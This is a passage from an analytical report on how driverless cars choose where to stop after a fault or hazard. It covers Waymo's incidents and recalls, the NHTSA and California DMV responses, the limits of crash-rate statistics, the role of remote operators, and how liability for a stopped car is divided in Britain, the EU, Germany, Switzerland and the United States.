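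Stops are more serious when they delay emergency crews. Carrier Management (2026) cites local reports that a Waymo in Dallas partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building in late May. In June, a police officer had to move a Waymo to clear the road for crews on their way to a gas explosion, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*. Another officer moved one while responding to a mass shooting. Leong (2026) reports in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* that emergency service leaders told regulators that driverless fleets, and Waymo's in particular, seemed to be "backsliding", with cars freezing on active roads.

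Under J3016, a car that stops in front of a fire engine may well have achieved a minimal risk condition, because the definition only concerns the risk of a crash. The people most at risk are waiting for the fire engine in a building several streets away. Gleirscher's risk maps and the example budgets of Warg and colleagues don't include them, although engineers could add a hazard or an incident type for delayed emergency crews.

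NHTSA (2026) responded on 8 July with a letter to developers of driverless systems. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that the agency had found "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers. Some had blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others had driven into emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison rejected the idea that these were rare "edge cases" and called the weakness a "functional insufficiency". ISO 21448 uses the same term for a function that is inadequate even though no part has failed.

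In the letter, NHTSA told developers to work on the problem immediately and to present their solutions at meetings it would schedule by the end of the month. The letter named no company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) says it was aimed at Waymo. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the letter is not a binding rule and sets no performance standard. Developers therefore can't tell from it how quickly a stopped car must move out of the way. California's new rules set a limit of two minutes after an order to clear an emergency zone, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*.

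Morrison's examples also require opposite corrections. A car that drives into an emergency scene should have stopped earlier, while one that blocks an ambulance should have moved. If engineers make cars quicker to stop when something looks odd, fewer may drive into emergency scenes, but more may block ambulances.

### Cars that should have stopped

Other incidents support the case for stopping. In May 2026, Waymo recalled its fifth- and sixth-generation systems over their response to flooded roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross. Driving into such water can lead to a loss of control.

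Slowing without stopping was the best available response for the car in the tunnel with a lorry behind it, but on a flooded road the same response takes a car into the water. No rule based on speed alone can be right in both places, because the danger of stopping depends mostly on what is behind the car, while the danger of continuing depends on what is ahead.

Freeway construction has caused Waymo more lasting trouble. The company paused its freeway service in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, and it filed a recall in June. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the filing described more than a dozen such cases. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, a copy of NHTSA's entry for the recall. Once inside a closed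 zone, a car could continue "driving at speed".

From 16 June, Waymo updated its software so that cars would avoid construction zones and recognise when they were in one. According to the recall entry, freeway driving resumed on 25 June. Holt (2026), in *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again*, reported the return only on 29 July, possibly because Waymo ran cars on freeways before offering the service to the public.

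The fix was not enough. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another came up behind a "traffic break" on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, police cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back, for instance while someone clears debris from the road ahead. The Waymo tried to pass and drove briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan thinks the car would probably have avoided hitting anything. But people may be standing on the road ahead, relying on the traffic break to keep cars away.

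On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where workers and equipment were present. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations before they return. The DMV has set no date for this. Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

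The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo also suspended its freeway service in the other states. The company had allowed freeway driving in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Its service on ordinary streets continued, as did freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel.

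Waymo announced two recalls on 20 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The first concerns closed freeway lanes. The recall documents list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which involved a collision or injury. As of 30 November, Waymo had no permanent remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways.

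The second recall concerns junctions where a police officer or another person directs traffic by hand. Some cars did not stay stopped when an officer signalled them to. As in the Cruise crash, the danger came from a stationary car moving off. Hogan expects such problems to need one fix after another, because a car also has to determine whether the person waving is a police officer and what to do if it loses sight of them.

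Keeping the cars off freeways is one way to restrict the ODD, as Kröger and Brettin recommend where a safe outcome isn't assured. As with the detour around the tunnel, the total risk could still rise, because the cars now make those trips on streets with more junctions and pedestrians.

### What crash comparisons show

Waymo can reply that a handful of alarming incidents should not outweigh a good record over millions of miles. According to Potter, the company reports 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that injure someone. If these figures are roughly right, a city that banned the cars because they sometimes block a road could have more crash injuries as a result.

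Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo calculated such figures in an earlier comparison, published in 2025, that covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver. They counted the crashes that Waymo had to report to NHTSA, regardless of fault, and divided by the miles driven. For the human rate, they used police crash records and mileage estimates from the same cities, and gave more weight to the areas where Waymos drive most. They also raised the human figure for injury crashes, because people don't report all of them to the police.

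This comparison is much fairer than one with the national average, which would include country roads and snowstorms that the cars never face. But the adjustment for unreported crashes is an estimate, and a larger adjustment makes the cars look better. The study also compares the cars with average drivers, a lower standard than the "competent and careful" driver in the UN rules. And it covered only ordinary streets, so it can't show that the cars are safe on freeways, where stopping in the lane is most dangerous.

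Serious crashes are also rare enough for chance to matter. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers would have had 20 serious crashes over some distance and the robotaxis had one, a reduction of 95%. A fleet that averaged five or six over that distance could still have only one by chance, so the true reduction might be nearer 70%, which would still be large. Deaths are even harder to compare. Roughly 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so ordinary drivers would have caused fewer than one death, on average, in the 61.5 million miles that Waymo drove in California.

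The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often on city streets is fairly strong, even though most of it comes from the company. But it doesn't show that their stops are safe, because it combines the stops with all the uneventful driving in between. A fleet could have a low overall crash rate and still make a few very dangerous stops, like the fleet with redundant parts in the earlier example. The cars may also crash less partly because they stop whenever their software has low confidence, though the published totals can't confirm this or rule it out. If it is true, these stops would also cause some of the blocked roads, and reducing either crashes or blockages might increase the other.

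### What the crash rates leave out

Crash rates count only collisions, so if a patient dies because a stationary taxi held up the ambulance, the death doesn't appear in the taxi's crash record. Suppose a fleet prevents 10 serious crashes a year but delays 200 ambulances by two minutes each. Whether the city is better off depends on how many of those 200 patients the delays harm, but crash statistics would reflect only the prevented crashes.

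Crash rates also do not show whether vehicles stop at the same time. A thousand cars that each stop for ten minutes are a nuisance if they stop on different days, but if they all stop in the same ten minutes during a power cut, they can close a district's roads just when fire crews need them. The number of stops per mile is the same in both cases.

Incident counts from the news don't give a failure rate, because the reports omit the number of lane closures the fleet passed. The recall lists 11 closed-lane incidents in 40 days, which would be a failure rate of one in 100 if the fleet passed 1,100 closures in that time, but one in 10,000 if it passed 110,000. The counts also can't show whether the June update helped. Waymo reported more than a dozen incursions before the update and 11 in the autumn, but the number of freeway trips may have changed a great deal in between.

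News reports are also a biased sample. People film robotaxis that block fire engines, but human drivers who do the same seldom make the national news. NHTSA's letter includes neither a count nor a comparison with human drivers, so it shows that there is a problem but not that driverless cars cause more of it per mile. One important difference is that a police officer can usually order a human driver to move, while an empty car may stay until somebody reaches the company or gets in and drives it away.

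Better figures may be coming. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that require companies to report vehicle immobilisations, system failures, hard braking and miles driven. Dividing immobilisations by miles would give the frequency of stops, but judging their risk would also require knowing where each car stopped and for how long. Even these data would miss close calls behind a stopped car, and SAE found that the UN reporting rules may leave them out too.

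### Getting the car moving again

After each of these stops, someone had to decide what to do next. Most research ends when the car stops, but Kröger and Brettin studied what happens afterwards. They considered private cars rather than taxi fleets, and their results rest on expert judgement from two brainstorming sessions.

Their list gives nearly 30 reasons for a stop, and the reason affects how the stop can end. Some are failures or changed conditions within the ODD, such as a loss of power, a dead spot in the radio network, flash ice, or a passenger who grabs the controls. Others arise when the car reaches the edge of its ODD. A last group covers events that designers overlooked or thought too unlikely to include. The list includes a failed traffic management system, which could describe San Francisco's dark signals, but no entry mentions a car waiting because its remote staff are too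 busy.

Kröger and Brettin traced five of the reasons through "scenario trees", which branch at each yes-or-no question until they reach an outcome. In most of the cases they examined, the car could start its manoeuvre safely and reach a minimal risk condition. In some, it would have kept driving in breach of the traffic rules or its own design limits. A remote operator who only responds to calls for help would never hear about such a car, so Kröger and Brettin ask whether someone outside the car needs to monitor it continuously. Waymo's cars have driven in closed freeway lanes, so this concern is not just theoretical.

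Once the car has stopped, the remote operator has to work out why, check the car's state, and decide whether it should stay there, "limp" to a better place or rejoin traffic. The best choice depends on where the car is and whether the cause of the stop has gone.

| Where the car has stopped | If the cause has gone | If the cause remains |
|---|---|---|
| In a motorway lane | Rejoin the traffic as soon as a check allows | Limp to the shoulder if the car can do so safely; otherwise stay |
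| On a motorway shoulder | Rejoin, unless merging with fast traffic is riskier than waiting | Stay, or limp to the next exit or parking area |
| In a lane on an urban or rural road | Rejoin or move to the roadside | Move slowly to the roadside, unless moving adds risk |
| Beside an urban or rural road | Rejoin | Wait for somebody to collect the car |

The point in the second row is less obvious. Suppose a car stops on the shoulder because of heavy rain, and the rain passes. The car works and is back within its ODD, but to leave it must accelerate from a standstill into fast traffic. The operator may reasonably decide that this is more dangerous than staying. A rule that lets a car leave as soon as the cause of the stop has gone would not account for the danger of merging.

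Kröger and Brettin regard stops on urban and rural roads as less critical than stops on motorways, because traffic is slower and drivers are more used to seeing stationary cars. This is plausible for the risk that somebody hits the stationary car. But a blocked road may well do more harm in a city, where more people might need an ambulance and the streets are narrower for it to get through. The comparison also leaves out collisions that happen while the car is still braking, which were frequent in Brettin and colleagues' city simulation.

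Sometimes every option is unacceptable, as with the damaged car in a motorway lane. Kröger and Brettin add that choosing between two such options could cause legal problems for the operator. The car could avoid this choice by driving a little further and stopping somewhere better. They acknowledge that this may take a long time for a manoeuvre that is supposed to be urgent, and it would have been the wrong thing for the Cruise car to do.

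Many branches of their trees end with the car returning to the road for a while to reduce the risk, sometimes with part of its system still defective. Returning the car to the road involves the same judgement as letting the tunnel car continue to the exit, except that a person makes it from a screen.

The operator is in a poor position to judge the situation. Most of what the operator knows comes from the car's sensors and software, which may have caused the stop. After a shift with little to do, the operator suddenly has to understand an unfamiliar scene, perhaps while looking after several other vehicles. Kröger and Brettin think mistakes are likely, though they may become less common with experience. They find it paradoxical that a technology meant to remove human error depends on a person in the most difficult situations.

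Under ISO 23793-1, a stopped car can resume driving only after human interaction with the system, whereas the EU's rules also accept the car's own checks. Kröger and Brettin think better systems could eventually do the whole check and plan the return to driving themselves. The Cruise crash shows how hard that could be, because the software that should have kept the car stopped was wrong about what the car had just hit.

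For now, they consider outside help indispensable, including people who can go to the car. Providing this help is harder for a fleet than for the private cars in their study. They also note that a shoulder may not have acceptable space for several stopped vehicles, even if it is safe for one.

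## Who answers for the remaining risk: vendor, operator or user

Whichever goal engineers choose, some risk remains, and somebody has to answer for it. Gleirscher and Kugele start from the premise that "risk ownership is likely to increase for vendors" as cars become more autonomous. Owning a risk can mean several things:

- Reducing it, for instance by fitting a second forward sensor.
- Justifying what is left, usually by giving an authority a safety case.
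- Paying for the harm after a crash.
- Facing prosecution or a regulatory penalty.

The duty to pay for a crash and the duty to prevent it can fall on different parties. If a privately owned car crashes because of a software error, the owner's insurer may pay, although only the manufacturer could have prevented the crash.

Gleirscher and Kugele link the change to regulatory certification, so they seem to mean mainly responsibility for reducing and justifying the risk. Their premise is convincing for that kind of responsibility, because only the vendor can redesign the system, and the vendor has most of the evidence about it. Who pays and who faces prosecution depend much more on the country.

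### Britain: a company answers for the driving

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* goes furthest in moving responsibility to vendors. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually a company, which has general responsibility for ensuring the vehicle continues to pass a "self-driving test". To pass, the vehicle must meet an "acceptably safe standard" and have an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law when it travels without anyone monitoring it. The minister assesses vehicles for particular places and circumstances, so a car could pass on motorways and fail in towns.

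The entity must also be in good financial standing. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that it needs enough money to update the software throughout the vehicle's life and to pay any penalties. A ten-year-old car may still need a correction to how it chooses a stopping place during fallback. General Motors' decision to stop funding Cruise's robotaxis shows that a company can leave the business quickly.

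If a vehicle commits a traffic infraction or no longer passes the test, regulators can fine the entity, order it to provide redress, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. They can also prosecute an entity that misleads them about safety or ignores a statutory notice. A badly chosen stop would therefore lead mainly to regulatory sanctions, though the entity could be prosecuted for lying about it.

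Under the UK Parliament's 2024 Act, the person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", is immune from offences that arise from the way the car drives itself. If the car causes an offence that takes place just after the user takes over, the user is still immune as long as they then drive as well as a careful and competent driver would. The user must still have a licence, stay awake and be sober. According to the Department for Transport, they may use the car's built-in screen but not a mobile phone.

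Some of the exceptions to the user's immunity concern fallback. When the car needs the user to take over, it issues a "transition demand" and allows a period for the handover. Once that period ends, the user is responsible for the driving, even if they haven't touched the wheel. But the car must also deal safely with a user who doesn't respond, and if its failure to do so leads to an offence, the user is immune again. If the user falls ill and the car stops just beyond a blind bend, their immunity could depend on whether stopping there counts as dealing with the situation "safely", a question the standards bodies have left open.

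Under another exception, a user who voluntarily leaves a stationary car has no immunity from offences arising from where it stopped. This is reasonable when the car has parked itself across a driveway and the user goes shopping. But if the car has stopped in a live motorway lane, the safest thing for the user may be to get out and stand behind the barrier. A court might decide that someone who leaves for fear of being hit has not left "voluntarily", but the wording doesn't settle this.

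The Act also makes the user prove part of the defence. In a criminal trial, someone who relies on the ordinary immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that no transition period had run out. If they argue instead that the car failed to deal safely with their lack of response, they only need to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Either way, the best evidence is likely to be the car's records, so the user will depend on data that the vendor controls.

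The heaviest penalties are for people who misuse the cars or interfere with traffic. Someone who sets off in an automated car that is obviously in a dangerous state could receive a life sentence if the car kills someone. In England and Wales, a person who endangers road users, causing an automated car to kill or seriously injure someone, could spend up to 14 years in prison.

Very little of this applies yet. The minister can't authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, and the government intends to put the statement before Parliament in 2027, according to Lightwood's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). So in December 2026, no car in Britain has an authorised self-driving entity. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety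 principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). A pilot programme for self-driving vehicles began in May 2026, according to Future Transport-News' *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles* (2026).

The government's draft statement of safety principles, published in June 2026, sets the driving of careful and competent humans as the minimum standard. The government considered a numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions, but left it out because it expects British fleets to be too small in the short to medium term to show whether they had met it. Vendors will instead have to demonstrate good driving behaviour. For fallback, the draft calls only for "appropriate strategies" when a vehicle may exceed its limits. The government also expects vehicles to obey traffic law, which might count against stopping in a live lane, even though ISO 23793-1 lets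 a car break traffic rules where this lowers the risk.

### Insurers pay first

The UK Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* requires the insurer of an automated vehicle to compensate people injured in an accident the vehicle causes while driving itself. These rules have been in force since April 2021, but they cover only vehicles that the government has listed as capable of driving themselves.

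The insurer must also compensate the person in the driving seat, whose own injuries ordinary compulsory insurance doesn't cover. The victim doesn't have to prove that the software was defective. After paying, the insurer can recover the money from anyone else who is liable, such as another driver or the manufacturer.

Users keep some responsibility. The insurance policy can exclude or limit payments to an insured person who failed to install an update they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. The insurer also owes nothing to the person in charge if the accident was wholly due to that person's negligence in letting the car drive itself when this wasn't appropriate.

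This arrangement is weak because the insurer may be unable to recover its money from the manufacturer. To do so, it needs data showing whether the ADS was active and what action it had planned. In 2025, the Department for Transport was still working out the data that companies should have to share with insurers. If insurers can't recover their costs, vehicle owners will pay for defects through their premiums, and manufacturers will have less reason to reduce the risk.

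### The EU's new liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes it easier to hold manufacturers liable. It replaces rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Some summaries give the date as 9 December because the EU corrected the text in May 2026. According to Product Law Perspective (2026), older products stay under the previous rules unless a substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones, so for several years two identical cars may be subject to different laws.

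Software updates can make it unclear whether the old or new rules apply to a car. Suppose a manufacturer's update lets a 2025 car drive without supervision. Unless product safety law sets its own test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee, and changes the hazard or increases the risk. A manufacturer that had planned the upgrade from the start might argue that its risk assessment foresaw the change, so the car should stay under the old rules.

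The directive counts software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be very difficult for a passenger who has no access to the car's code. A court must therefore presume a defect in certain situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has to disclose.
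- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.
- Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. This defence isn't available if the cause is software, or a missing safety update, that is still within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This probably wouldn't help a company whose test programme was too short to reveal a rare but foreseeable failure, because the failure was still discoverable.

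Releasing a better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective, so manufacturers can improve the way their cars stop without admitting fault. But a court must take recalls into account. Manufacturers can't exclude or limit their liability to an injured person by contract.

The directive's main gap is that it covers only harm from defective products. A car could choose reasonably between two dangerous options and still injure someone. If the court finds no defect, the victim has to rely on other law, such as the rules for ordinary traffic accidents. Companies also can't use the directive to recover their own losses, and it excludes property used only for professional purposes. The owner of a damaged lorry, for instance, would have to claim in some other way.

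### Germany: the keeper pays and the supervisor oversees

Germany already had strict traffic liability and has kept it for automated cars. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the research service of the German parliament, describes the law as of May 2026. The keeper of a vehicle, usually its owner, is liable for the harm its operation causes, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. The only general exception is force majeure, which normally doesn't include a technical defect or an automation error. Victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer.

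This protects victims well because it makes no difference to them whether a person or a computer was driving. But the cost falls first on someone who can't change the software. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages consider the division of responsibility between insurers and manufacturers the greatest remaining liability problem for the market.

A 2021 German law on level 4 cars introduced the "technical supervisor", a remote operator who can deactivate the vehicle. After an accident, German law presumes that a human driver was at fault unless the driver shows otherwise. A technical supervisor, by contrast, is liable only if a claimant shows that they negligently or intentionally breached their duties.

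This seems fair, given how little a remote operator may know about the scene. The car must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and, if it would endanger people, refuse it and go to a minimal risk condition instead. If the car wrongly refuses to leave a live lane, the supervisor may have done everything correctly, and the fault would lie with the system. The supervisor and the system could share the blame if the car wrongly accepts a dangerous instruction.

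Keepers also have to maintain the cars. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the German digital industry association Bitkom objects to a full inspection every 90 days, which it considers disproportionate because automated vehicles diagnose themselves continuously. Self-diagnosis is a good reason to inspect less often but a weak one to rely on the car alone, because a technician with a test target could detect a slightly misaligned sensor that the car might miss.

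### Operators in Switzerland, Britain and Texas

German and Swiss operators must both check the manoeuvres that a stopped car proposes. Kröger and Brettin report that the rules differ when the ADS can't get the car moving. A German supervisor must suggest another manoeuvre if the car requests one, and may have to deactivate the ADS. In Switzerland, only a driver who is physically present may then move the car.

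The Swiss rule prevents a remote operator from moving a car over somebody whom its cameras don't show. But the car may then stand in a lane until a driver arrives. If the driver takes 40 minutes and a remote operator would have needed two, the car is exposed to traffic for 20 times as long, so the rule suits a quiet road better than a tunnel.

In Britain, a licensed operator will oversee journeys on which nobody in the car is in charge, and will have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. The Department for Transport expects that operators may hire other companies to do some of this work but will keep the legal responsibility for it. It also thinks that advice from remote assistants should not be safety-critical and that the ADS should remain responsible for how the vehicle drives.

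This suggests a useful way to divide responsibility for a stopped car. The self-driving entity would answer for where the car stopped, and the operator for how long it stayed there. The division would be less clear if the car stopped in a bad place because the operator was slow to answer a request, as happened to Waymo during the power cut in San Francisco. One company may hold both roles, which would make it harder to shift blame from one role to the other. The operator licensing rules don't exist yet, and the government was collecting evidence on them until March 2026.

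Texas has a simpler rule. A 2017 state law treats the owner of the ADS as the operator under traffic law, even if nobody is in the vehicle. A 2025 law also requires companies to get state authorisation before they run driverless vehicles commercially. The ownership rule works well for a fleet company that owns both the vehicles and the software. It is less clear for a private car, whose buyer owns the hardware but typically has only a licence to use the software.

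### Users who supervise or stand ready

At level 2, the driver normally answers for any crash, as in an ordinary car, but courts can hold the vendor partly responsible. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot, a level 2 system, killed a young woman and badly injured her companion. The jury put the rest of the responsibility on the driver, who had reached down for a dropped phone. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

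The jury verdict shows that a vendor can still be liable when someone else is called the driver, though it doesn't bind other courts and a different jury might have divided the blame differently. Holding the vendor partly liable is sensible because it can influence how well people supervise the system, for example by monitoring their attention or limiting where the system works.

At level 3, responsibility passes from the vendor to the user within seconds. Under German law, the driver may turn away from the traffic while the system drives. They must take over without delay when the system prompts them, and also when they recognise, or ought to recognise, that the conditions for using it no longer exist. The second duty is awkward because a driver who looks away, as the law allows, may be at fault for missing something they could have noticed only by looking.

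The car records when the system was in use and when it asked the driver to take over, which helps a court decide whether the driver was slow or the system was faulty. The length of the handover period matters as much. UN Regulation 157 requires at least ten seconds. According to the Department for Transport, the late 2025 draft of the wider UN rules set no minimum and left manufacturers to justify the period in their safety case. Under that draft, a vendor would propose when its own responsibility ends, so regulators should examine that part of the safety case especially closely.

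Few German drivers now face this problem. Mercedes-Benz and BMW obtained approval for level 3 systems but announced in early 2026 that they would drop them because of high costs and low demand. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages don't list liability among the reasons.

### The United States: certify first, answer later

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so they don't have to persuade a federal authority in advance that an ADS is safe. NHTSA acts afterwards, mainly through investigations and recalls. Complying with federal safety standards doesn't protect a manufacturer from lawsuits, because federal law expressly preserves liability under judge-made common law. The threat of large damages therefore partly substitutes for the advance approval required in Europe.

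Leaving liability to the courts lets companies introduce new systems quickly, and a jury can consider a danger that no regulator anticipated. But the legal process starts only after someone has been hurt or a problem has come to light. Results also vary by state, because each has its own rules for dividing blame.

California also requires driverless fleets to hold state permits, which the DMV can suspend or restrict, as it did with Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026. Police used to have nobody to ticket when they stopped an empty car, but state law now lets them issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

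### Promises and safety cases

Vendors sometimes say publicly that they will take responsibility. When Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot, its level 3 system, its statements led to headlines that the company would accept responsibility for crashes while the system was driving. Such a statement can reassure buyers, and a lawyer might quote it in court, but a customer may find it hard to enforce unless it is also in a contract. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper remains liable to victims whatever the manufacturer has said.

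Tesla makes no such promise for its supervised system. The name Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and the owner's manual make clear that the driver remains responsible. But in December 2025, the California DMV adopted an administrative judge's decision that Tesla's earlier marketing of its driver assistance was misleading. Tesla both makes and operates its robotaxis, so when one has nobody in the driving seat, the company can't blame a driver for failing to intervene.

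Waymo and Aurora, a developer of driverless lorries, have published outlines of their safety cases. Aurora's top-level claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, while Waymo aims to show the absence of unreasonable risk. Outsiders can use these outlines to check whether each company has considered fallback and how it decides that a risk is acceptable. But much of the evidence remains private. A safety case also does not commit a company to pay compensation, so a company that has justified its risk carefully could still contest every claim for damages.

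### Who answers for a stop in a live lane

Suppose a level 4 car loses a sensor, correctly calculates that stopping in its lane is the safest state it can still reach, and stops. A lorry following too closely hits it, injuring the car's passenger and the lorry driver.

| Arrangement | Who pays the passenger first | Who may bear the cost in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, with the 2024 Act in full operation | The car's insurer, if the car at least partly caused the crash | The lorry's insurer, or the manufacturer if the car was defective |
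| Germany | The insurer of the car's keeper or of the lorry's keeper | The manufacturer if the car was defective, or the technical supervisor if negligent |
| EU product liability, for cars sold after 8 December 2026 | The manufacturer, if the car was defective | The manufacturer, with a possible share from the lorry's side |
| United States | Whoever loses or settles the lawsuit | Depends on the state and the jury |

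If the car had been at level 2, its driver would have been expected to steer it out of the lane, and would probably have to answer for leaving it there.

The British rules leave two questions open. One is whether the car "caused" the accident. Under the UK Parliament's 2018 Act, the car need only have partly caused it, but a court might decide that the lorry driver was the only cause, and the passenger would then have to claim from the lorry's insurer. The other is whether a stationary car is "driving itself". The Act defines this by the car's mode of operation, not its movement, so a car waiting with its ADS switched on probably qualifies. This is less certain if the fault has shut down the ADS or a remote driver has taken control.

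In Germany, the passenger doesn't need to show that the stop was a mistake, because the keeper is liable either way. The safety of the stop matters when the insurer tries to recover its money from the manufacturer. If the insurer can show that the car could have reached a safer place, it might argue that the car broke a mandatory safety requirement, because German law requires it to stop somewhere "as safe as possible". If the court agreed, it would presume a defect under the new EU rules, which would make the safest possible state a legal test as well as an engineering goal. No court appears to have ruled on this argument yet, and a manufacturer could reply that "as safe as possible" means as safe as was possible for the damaged car.

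The ADS has failed by Smith's standard of the expected stop, even though it made the best choice available. A passenger could reasonably say they were entitled to expect a second sensor, or one that didn't break. The car may therefore be defective even if the decision to stop was faultless, and the manufacturer would have to defend the whole design.

The lorry driver's mistake wouldn't reduce what a liable manufacturer owes the passenger under the European Parliament and Council's directive. If the passenger loses €300,000 and the lorry driver is 70% to blame, the passenger can still claim the full amount from the manufacturer, which can then try to recover €210,000 from the lorry driver's side under national law. If the lorry driver claims for their own injuries, the court may reduce the award because they were partly at fault.

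Dividing crash costs by fault could give vendors a financial reason to program their cars less safely, even if the division seems fair. In an invented example, stopping in the lane carries a 1 in 200 chance of a £1 million crash, and driving slowly to the exit carries a 1 in 800 chance of an equally costly one. The expected crash cost is £5,000 for stopping and £1,250 for driving out. If the vendor pays only 20% when a lorry runs into its stationary car but the full amount when its moving car hits something, its own expected cost is £1,000 for stopping and £1,250 for driving out. The vendor would therefore save money by programming the car to stop, although stopping is four times as likely to lead to a crash.

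Liability alone therefore may not lead vendors to choose the safest state. A regulator could correct this by requiring vendors to justify their choice with figures that count every crash in full, including those in which another driver is to blame. Warg and colleagues' accident budgets already count crashes this way.
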